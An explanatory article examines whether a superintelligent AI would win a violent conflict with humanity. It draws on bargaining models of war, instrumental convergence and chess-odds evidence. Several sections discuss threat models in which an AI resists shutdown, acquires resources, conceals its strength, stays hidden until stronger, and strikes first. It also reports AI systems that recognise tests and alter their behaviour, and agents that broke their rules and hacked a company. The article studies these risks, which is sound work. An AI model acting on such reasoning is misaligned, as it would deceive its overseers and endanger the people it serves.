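# Would a superintelligent AI defeat humanity in a violent conflict, and would everyone die?

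## What does it mean to say that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy, science and persuasion. Nobody has built one, though several companies say they are trying. Some researchers argue that if a superintelligence came into violent conflict with humanity, it would win and everyone would die as a result.

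The fear reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and the most cited researchers in the field, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement left open how extinction would happen and whether it would involve a fight.

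Superintelligence differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. According to the paper, a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. An AI of any ability is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. It need not be hostile, since it could cause harm as a by-product of pursuing some other aim, and according to the paper it need not be conscious either.

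Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that people also use "doom" for different outcomes. Human extinction is the death of every human. The collapse of civilisation could leave many millions alive. An AI takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over the world against humans' will, whether or not humans survive. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% may mean any of these.

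AI could cause a catastrophe without open conflict. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence overtly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser harms from AI erode economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The claim that an AI would defeat humanity belongs to the decisive hypothesis.

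### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". An AI with such a lead could take control of the world even if everyone else opposed it. A state or company could also hold this advantage if it kept its AI obedient.

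Whether a given lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The concept is hard to apply even with hindsight. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post about Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested Cortés and Pizarro as examples, since each overthrew a large empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards had also brought diseases and recruited many local allies. The same reader also suggested the early American monopoly on atomic bombs, but someone objected that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and industry to Germany.

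It may be much harder for an AI to rule humanity than to kill a very large number of people. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI with a major but not decisive advantage could cause such a catastrophe but could not take and keep control.

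An AI might attack even if its odds of winning were poor. Sotala imagines two AI systems, each able to win if it prepares for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each may do best to act early. He also doubts that an AI would have to be superintelligent in every field to be dangerous, since one skilled enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation could do enormous damage.

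### Why many different goals point toward power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He credits Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on this subject in 2008. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have a reason to resist being shut down or reprogrammed, because either would stop the calculation. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers and energy, with no obvious limit, because they would let it calculate more decimals. It would have these reasons even without an instinct for survival. Bostrom adds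 that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or that faces rivals of similar power. The argument therefore establishes that a wide range of AI systems would have some reason to seek power, but how much that reason would weigh against others depends on the situation.

### Five steps

Earlier versions of the argument usually have two parts. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the subject for two decades, argues that a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to disempower and wipe out humanity, and that it would be able to do so. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead uses the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies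 the "survival stories" in which humanity lives on into the far future.

For a question about war these divisions are too coarse. "Destroy humanity" covers a quarrel, a fight, a victory and the killing of every last person, and neither pair has a separate place for what happens to the AI afterwards. Granted that somebody builds a superintelligence, the claim contains five steps:

1. The AI's goals conflict with those of humanity.
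2. The conflict turns violent.
3. The AI wins, in the sense that humans can no longer stop it.
4. Every human being dies.
5. The AI survives.

Any of them can fail. Developers might give the system goals that are acceptable to people. Two sides with opposed goals might still prefer a bargain to a war, as states usually do. An AI that attacks might lose because it misjudged its strength or struck too early. A victorious AI might be unable to reach every island and bunker, or might have no reason to try. And an AI that killed everyone might then stop running because no one would be left to operate the power stations and chip factories.

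Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps up to extinction makes the claim look weaker than it may be. If each step had a probability of 80%, given the ones before, the probability of extinction would be about 41%. To reach 90%, the steps would have to average more than 97% each. But the steps share causes, since an AI capable enough to win easily is also more likely to be capable of hunting down survivors. Extinction also does not strictly need a war. MIRI argues that a superintelligence building machinery at great speed could make the Earth uninhabitable through waste heat and other by-products, without regarding humans as opponents. MIRI also argues that such a system could attempt many methods of takeover at once, and only one of them would have to work.

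### Four endings

Once goals conflict, events can end in four ways.

| Ending | Humans | AI | Step that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI wins and survives | Dead, or alive without control | Keeps running and can maintain itself | Whether the AI survives its victory |
| Humans win | Alive, perhaps after terrible losses | Destroyed, or under human control | Whether the AI wins |
| Both lose | Dead | Stops running, at once or after some time | Whether the AI survives its victory |
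| Settlement | Alive, with a share of control | Keeps running, with a share of control | Whether the conflict turns violent |

The same step separates the top row from the third. A self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the machines and industry to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans died, would be left in sole control of the planet after the war. A dependent AI, which sooner or later stops without human labour and human-run infrastructure, would not last long after killing everyone. The result would be the extinction of technological life, meaning the end of every being or machine on Earth that can sustain technology. An AI that caused this would never have held a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because neither it nor anyone else would be left to dominate the world.

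Whether every human dies doesn't determine who wins, but it matters more to the people concerned than anything else in the list. An AI could win, survive and leave some of humanity alive under its rule, which would be a takeover without extinction. If an attack wrecked civilisation and also disabled the AI, few of the scattered survivors would call it a victory. The two sides could also reach a settlement after fighting began, as states at war often do.

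### Who holds what

MIRI takes the strongest position. Its research leadership puts the likelihood of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. That figure covers every step leading to extinction, including a company building a superintelligence. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence until somebody knows how to align it.

Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, doubt that an AI catastrophe would lead to human extinction. One of them, Michael Vermeer, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. He and his colleagues studied whether an AI could cause human extinction and, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, found that it would be possible but extremely difficult.

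Other critics reject an earlier step in the argument. Some do not accept the premise of superintelligence. They hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much human work without overturning the basic order of economies and states. Others question whether a superintelligent AI's goals would conflict with ours. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. A few writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would adopt the values that impartial and ideally rational people would hold. Rendall and colleagues consider that hope philosophically contested, and note that an AI might recognise such values without acting on them.

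Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, find that many people who expect a superintelligence to bring its owner world dominance agree with MIRI that it could outmanoeuvre humanity if it escaped control. These people are more optimistic than MIRI because they expect engineers to find a way to keep control in time.

The probabilities people give in this debate deserve little weight as measurements of the risk. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has at different times put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, put the existential threat at above 50%, and more recently given a figure of 10–20%. He told CNN, as quoted by Axios, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

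### AI systems in late 2026

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published early in 2026, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios cited that finding in September and wrote that, to do so, an AI would have to be much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

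Developers have since released stronger models, and some items on the list look less remote than they did. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that leading systems can often tell when humans are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, citing OpenAI's documentation for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, among other evidence. They also point to systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them, including the OpenAI agents that hacked into the company Hugging Face in July. AI agents now do so much of the programming in AI development that, according to Rendall and colleagues, AI is arguably beginning to speed up its own improvement. They still describe superintelligence as a theoretical possibility. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts produced a combined estimate of a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters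 now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

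## Why might a conflict between humans and AI end in war instead of a bargain?

States with opposed interests usually settle their disputes without fighting, because war destroys things both sides value. If humans and a misaligned AI wanted the same land, energy or computers, they could likewise divide them and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) modeled this reasoning to examine why rational leaders ever go to war.

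### The bargaining model of war

In the model, everything the two sides dispute has a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability *p*, and humans win all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, the AI loses *a* and humans lose *h* from the fighting. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans.

The AI does better than it would in a war under any agreement that gives it more than p − a. Humans do better under any agreement that gives the AI less than p + h, since they then keep more than 1 − p − h. So any agreement that gives the AI a share between p − a and p + h is better for both sides than war. Political scientists call these shares the bargaining range.

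Suppose that p is 0.6, a is 0.1 and h is 0.15. War is then worth 0.5 to the AI and 0.25 to humans, so both would prefer any agreement that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.75. That range is 0.25 wide, which equals the amount war would destroy. A stronger AI could demand more, but its strength would not by itself cause a war. If p rose to 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.95 but stay just as wide.

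The costs a and h measure damage relative to the value of winning. An AI that cared enormously about winning would count the loss of a few data centres as minor, so the bargaining range would be narrow.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they don't know it. They must be able to divide the prize finely or compensate each other, which he thinks states can usually do, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Finally, each side must like getting half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. He thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, though Hitler may have.

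An AI might not be so cautious. One that cared mainly about near-total control might value a share of the prize at the cube of that share, so half would be worth only an eighth as much to it as the whole. With the numbers above, it would need about 0.79 of the prize to prefer peace, but humans would concede at most 0.75, so no division would be acceptable to both sides.

Even when a bargaining range exists, rational sides may fail to reach an agreement within it. Fearon finds two main reasons for this. The sides may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

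Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong and co-author of *AI Survival Stories*, applies the model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025). He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power, and argues that war between them and humans is relatively likely even if both sides act rationally. The systems would not need a state of their own to fight. Many copies of one system could act together, or AI systems could rebel inside an existing country, and most human wars today are civil wars.

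### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides may have no bargain they would both accept if each is too optimistic about winning. For example, with the same costs of 0.1 and 0.15, the AI might put its chance of winning at 0.8 while humans put it at 0.5. The AI would then demand at least 0.7, and humans would offer at most 0.65. In general, no bargain is possible when the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the combined costs of war.

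Goldstein thinks that an AI's strength would be unusually hard to judge. Its score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a probability of winning a war. The two sides might fight over networks and data instead of territory, using weapons that affect only one of them, since a pathogen or nerve gas may not harm a computer. Rival states can often learn from earlier wars, but humans and AIs have never fought one. Developers know little about how trained systems reach their decisions, and these systems often behave unexpectedly in conditions that differ from their training. AI systems may also make decisions far faster than people, which would have hard-to-predict effects on each side's chance of winning.

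Two sides that are uncertain about a war can still agree on the odds, but Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to analyse the evidence differently. He also expects people to be overconfident. Many doubt that an AI could be a real agent, and a leader who thinks of AI systems as docile tools may treat victory as certain and see nobody to bargain with. Such a leader may not reconsider even if the AI stands firm. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government in a crisis concluded from its opponent's refusal to back down that its own military chances were worse than it had thought.

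The stronger side cannot always prove its strength without giving up some of its advantage. Fearon uses the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 as an example. Japanese leaders knew much more than the Russians about the Japanese army's recent reforms and training. But the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a way to disable a country's power grid would be in a similar position, since proving it would help engineers fix the weakness. Tests may not show how strong an AI is either, given the evidence from Rendall and colleagues that leading systems often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour.

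Later theory strengthens this part of the argument. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) separates uncertainty about strength from uncertainty about how much a side minds the losses from fighting. If both sides know the balance of power, a division in proportion to strength is acceptable to both, however much each minds the losses. If each side's strength is known only to itself, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when the sides can sign a binding treaty. Strong opponents must receive more than weak ones or they will fight, but that gives weak opponents a reason to pose as strong, and only some risk of war deters them. Most of the uncertainties that Goldstein lists are about strength, so this result applies to them.

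A superintelligence might estimate the odds very well, but that would not restore the bargaining range if humans were still wrong. With the same costs, an AI that correctly put its chance of winning at 0.9 would demand at least 0.8, while humans who put the AI's chance at 0.1 would offer no more than 0.25.

### Power that shifts over time

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning can still fight if they expect those odds to change. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain on humans: models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly speed up their own improvement.

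This example uses invented numbers. There are two periods, each with a prize worth 1. Whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes. Humans would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| | Worth to humans | Worth to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Peace, on the best terms humans could get | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

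In the second row, the AI gives up the whole first prize. It can't credibly promise to be as generous in the second period, because a war would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to it and it would accept no less, leaving humans at most 0.2. War now is worth more to humans than the best peace they can expect, so they attack.

Both sides would do better than war if humans took the whole first prize and 0.4 of the second, which would give humans 1.4 and the AI 0.6. But this deal faces a commitment problem. Once the second period arrived, the AI could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would have no reason to hand over the 0.4. As Fearon points out, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

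The result depends on humans being strong now and expecting a steep decline. If their chance of winning today were only 0.5, war would be worth 0.9 to them and they would have no reason to start one. If their later chance were 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace could be worth as much as 1.4. Goldstein also regards sudden jumps in ability as among the most dangerous changes, citing later work in which Fearon argues that rational sides may be able to keep bargaining through a continuous shift in power.

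Historians have found that fear of a rival's growing power has motivated real wars and attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

The rising side may also see the attack coming and strike first. Fearon compares the general problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No agreement can hold without an enforcer if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. If those costs were 0.25, a rise from 0.45 to 0.75 would be enough. He thinks such extreme cases are rare among states, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons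 before July 1914. A smaller first-strike advantage would still narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept and make other causes of war more dangerous.

Some concessions would weaken the side that makes them in every later dispute. Goldstein's examples are an AI accepting an off-switch and humans granting AI systems the right to improve themselves. More generally, giving resources to a rival can make it a bigger threat and so lead to further demands. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They note that a series of short agreements may avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth, but this would help little with an off-switch, which shifts power all at once.

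### Missing focal points

Goldstein's last main cause is about how far a war would go once it had started. Enemies often limit their wars, for instance by sparing cities or confining the fighting to a third country. Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and its opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

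The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find limits on war through focal points, options that stand out to everyone without discussion, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. According to Goldstein, these limits usually work because both sides have something similar to lose. One army spares the other's civilians so that its own will be safe. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people. Distance also would not weaken an AI's attack as it does an army's. Without such parallels, even a rule of answering like with like is hard to apply, and Goldstein fears that the conflict would drift toward total war.

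This argument seems weaker than the one about power shifts. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states in this type of game would fail to find the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. AI systems and humans could presumably talk too, and could agree on limits that neither would have guessed otherwise. Talk would help less if each side also suspected that the other might be determined to wage total war. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a small chance that the opponent is a committed aggressor can lead even sides that want only security to attack out of fear. Communication sometimes helps, but in general it can't remove that danger without a binding treaty.

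### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein suggests better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence as people do. To limit power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, he would keep military and civilian AI systems apart and perhaps give AI systems bodies or a territory such as Antarctica. He also takes up the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish price lists for acts of war. Such a list might name, for each human city, a computing cluster that the AI would lose if it destroyed the city.

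His other proposals are political. Developers could build AI systems with very different designs to make it hard for them to act together, and governments could tie AI systems to existing countries by granting them some rights. He also suggests making AI systems citizens of democracies, or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies almost never fight each other.

Some of these measures conflict. A territory and a government would give AI systems something to lose, but would also help them organise and arm. The cap on capabilities follows most directly from the model. In the two-period example, a limit that kept the later human chance of victory at 0.3 would make a peaceful agreement possible. If the agreement gave humans what they expected from war, the AI would get 0.7, more than the 0.5 it expected from war now. A rising power can therefore have reason to accept limits on its own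 growth, and Fearon notes that European states sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason.

A cap would be hard to achieve because it would have to bind rival companies and governments, each of which would gain by exceeding it. Developers are currently moving in the opposite direction by leaving much of the programming in AI development to AI agents. Divisions among humans could also start a war that was against humanity's overall interest. For example, Goldstein mentions that leaders might attack AI systems to distract voters from unemployment.

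He restricts his argument to a wide middle range of AI power. Systems much weaker than humans would pose little threat. If one side is vastly stronger, he thinks strategic models no longer apply because that side's costs of conflict become negligible, as when people step on ant-hills. His paper is therefore mainly about the period, if there is one, before a superintelligence has overwhelming power, and it gives no direct estimate of what that superintelligence would do.

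### Would an AI prefer to trade?

A common reply is that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Goldstein himself has developed this reply with the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that present law makes conflict more likely because an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI would have reason to resist, and the government might then intervene. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

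They think several simple remedies would fail. Threatening an AI with punishment adds little if it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would depend on a promise that humans might not keep as the AI became more powerful. Such a right also creates no new wealth to share, so whether it prevented war would depend heavily on what each side could gain by attacking. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

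Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations can. Humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for one type of cancer. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both parties gain from it. Over many years, the gains from billions of such deals could far exceed what either side could win in a war that ended this trade. In Fearon's model, the loss of trade makes war worse for each side, which widens the bargaining range.

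A bargain requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that an AI can use an hour to do either research worth $1,000 or maintenance worth $50, and that a person can do the same maintenance in five hours. The AI gains by paying the person anything less than $50, because the maintenance gets done and the AI can spend its hour on research. An AI may therefore still gain from hiring people long after it has surpassed them.

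Comparative advantage does not guarantee peace. An AI could gain by trading with people who keep their land, power stations and mines, but it might gain more by seizing those things and running them with its own machines. If AI systems could cheaply make more robots and computers, the wage worth paying a person might fall below the cost of feeding them. The proposal could also lead into Ethelred's trap, because an AI that earned computing power and property would become a more formidable opponent.

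Trade between countries gives only modest support to the idea that trade prevents war. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may help explain why economically interdependent countries are less likely to fight, but the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914. They do not present their proposal as a complete solution, and they apply it to AI systems of roughly human-level power, with a wide margin either way. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. They add that even a superintelligence might have something to lose by attacking if human labour remained valuable to it.

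### What humans could ask for

Fearon's model also limits the terms of any settlement. An AI that has a probability p of winning a war, and would lose a by fighting it, will not accept less than p − a, so humans can get at most 1 − p + a. If p is 0.6 and a is 0.1, humans can get at most half of everything. If p rises to 0.99 and a falls to 0.01, they can get at most 2%. If the AI is certain to win, they can get at most a, the amount the AI would lose by destroying them.

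Whether people could live on that share depends on what is being divided. Farming takes up about a third of the Earth's land, so 1% of the planet would support far fewer people than are alive today. If the resources of other planets and stars are included, 1% could be far more than humanity has ever had. But people would need land, food and breathable air from the start, when an AI that wanted to expand quickly might find the same resources most useful. A peaceful agreement could therefore leave most people much worse off than they are now, or leave room for only some of them.

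People could get better terms by giving the AI more to lose from a war. They could be useful trading partners, or keep the ability to wreck things the AI values. An AI that still needed human labour to run would lose far more by killing everyone than one that didn't, though it might attack anyway if it expected to be shut down. The limit on those terms also depends on the AI having no other reason to spare people, such as slight concern for their welfare.

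Humans would be best placed to demand good terms while the AI was still weak, but its promises would be hard to trust if it would later be strong enough to break them. An AI might be able to bind itself in ways a government can't, for instance by rewriting its own goals so that it valued keeping the agreement. But humans would have to verify the change, and they could not do that reliably without a much better understanding of how trained systems reach their decisions.

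## Would greater intelligence be enough to win?

The terms humans could get from a misaligned AI depend mostly on how likely it is to win a war. People who think a superintelligence would almost certainly win usually give its intelligence as the reason. They point to cases in which a smarter or more advanced side dominated another, and argue that humans would be the weaker side next time. They rarely claim to know which weapons the AI would use.

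AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introduction for general readers, uses "intelligence" to mean any trait that helps in making effective decisions, not only skill at puzzles. Greater intelligence in this broad sense helps in a war almost by definition. It is less clear how much it helps, and whether it can make up for having far fewer factories, weapons and soldiers.

### Humans and chimpanzees

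Chimpanzees are stronger than people, weight for weight, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. AISafety.info argues that humans hold this power because they are smarter. It adds that humans would defeat chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees united and were as numerous as humans. A superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage over humans.

This comparison assumes that humans owe their advantage to individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that culture, the knowledge people inherit from earlier generations, mattered more. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate the same fern as the local people but did not know how to prepare it safely. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it posed little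 threat to chimpanzees. A crowd of people without tools or inherited knowledge might well lose a fight against an equal number of chimpanzees.

An AI would start with inherited knowledge, though. Developers train current systems on much of what people have written, and they can copy a trained system in full, which nobody can do with an experienced engineer. But some knowledge is not written down, including much of what chip factory staff know about keeping the machines running.

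A bigger weakness of the comparison is that chimpanzees did not build humans and could never inspect them or switch them off. Any AI would at first run on computers that people own. The history of the two species is therefore a poor guide to a conflict that begins while people still control the AI's hardware, though a large gap in ability may well lead to dominance in the end.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

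A novice who plays Magnus Carlsen can be almost sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could reliably predict the moves, he would play as well as Carlsen. AISafety.info uses this example to explain why nobody can describe exactly how a superintelligence would win. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by MIRI, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

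Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, give the argument its best-known form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will go. They think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. Their book includes an invented story of a takeover, but only as an illustration, so finding a mistake in the story doesn't refute the argument. The story also adds little support for the argument, which has to rest on its general premises.

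In ordinary chess, it is very safe to predict that a much stronger player will win. A player whose Elo rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal applies this formula to his own rating of about 1100 and gets a 1 in 24,000 chance against Carlsen and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

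Greater skill helps only in games where better play can change the result. Noughts and crosses has just 255,168 possible sequences of play, and any careful player can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. AISafety.info agrees that a superintelligence's advantage depends on a large and complex space of strategies, but says the real world has one. MIRI thinks a smarter opponent would be even harder to outmanoeuvre in real life than in chess, because real life offers many more options.

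That seems right about the world as a whole, but an AI in a particular situation may have few options. If engineers cut the power to the only building that holds a copy of the system, no plan will help it after that. The world's complexity helps the AI only to the extent that it can already act in many places.

The prediction also assumes that the two sides' forces are not too unequal. A grandmaster with only a king will lose to any competent amateur. Players have long evened out chess games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called playing at odds. These games can be used to test how much inequality skill can overcome.

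### Chess with missing pieces

In 2023 titotal played the chess engine Stockfish at several handicaps. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. At the rook handicap, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and needed about 30 more before he won.

He tried to avoid gross mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the traditional count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Against an opponent with no queen, he began with 39 points to 30. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would lead 27 to 18, which is a proportionally larger advantage, and his opponent would have fewer ways to surprise him. He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome.

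Stockfish was a weak test of that idea because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it has little reason to prefer a trap that a person would probably fall into. Versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, are a better test. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains their approach with rock-paper-scissors. Picking at random keeps a player from being exploited, but a player who knows the opponent's habits can win more often by exploiting them. When playing at odds, Leela likewise chooses moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent but tend to work against people.

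Chess engines playing with a handicap have done much better than titotal's games would suggest. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions of Leela on his home computers, reported three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Nakamura lost the most lopsided match 14–2 with an extra knight, a result also reported in The Spectator's *Man and machine*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with slower games, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight.

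| Leela's handicap | Time for each human player | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes a game) | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz, mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | Classical, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds | 17 players with ratings from 1900 to 2463 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
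| Queen, for a human knight | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 1 second | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Bullet (very fast games) | Nakamura | Drawn match |

Xiong was the only player with a winning score in the queen-for-knight contest at that speed, though masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games.

With an hour and a half to think in the classical games, people saw through many more of the program's traps than in blitz. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its program, playing without a rook, performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games. The organisers estimate that Leela without a rook would be evenly matched in classical games with a player rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight with one rated about 2600. The world's best players, rated around 2800, should therefore still beat it at either handicap if they have enough time.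 They would have to play very carefully, since nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

These figures come mostly from the people who run the program. Online results may also overstate its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying, and that many players play worse because they copy the program's fast pace. The Jerusalem event avoided some of these problems because it had prize money and measures against cheating.

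The program has also improved. In 2024 David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, beat an earlier version that played without a knight. Navara cut his own thinking time to give it a better chance, according to Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster. Navara exchanged queens when he could and kept his positions simple. A year later a stronger version beat Nakamura 14–2 at the same handicap. The players and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but an advantage large enough to beat one version of a program may be too small against a later one.

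### From chess to war

The Leela games are good evidence that superior skill can matter even against an opponent with a large material advantage. They also suggest that skill matters more when people have to decide quickly, and an AI that thinks much faster than humans could exploit this.

But the material gaps in these games are small. When the computer plays without a rook, the human has 39 points of material to its 34, or about 15% more. When it plays without a queen, the human has 30% more. An AI running in a few data centres could face a whole planet's armies, factories and power stations. Chess results are weak evidence about a conflict with odds of thousands to one, and titotal concedes that human generals have won battles at far greater disadvantages than 30%.

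Greater intelligence could be a bigger advantage in war than in chess. Chess players see the whole board and know that the game has begun. They take turns, so someone who thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move at a time. They can't invent new pieces or persuade an enemy piece to change sides. titotal lists secrecy, new technology and betrayal among the factors that would favour an AI in a real conflict.

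He thinks the AI's dependence on human electricity and computers could matter more than its intelligence, at least if people discovered the danger early. Intelligence would be little help against a missile already flying toward its servers. A reader of his essay replied that early discovery is itself a contest of intelligence, since an AI that expected to lose an open fight would avoid starting one. Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI could stay hidden until it had gained more resources.

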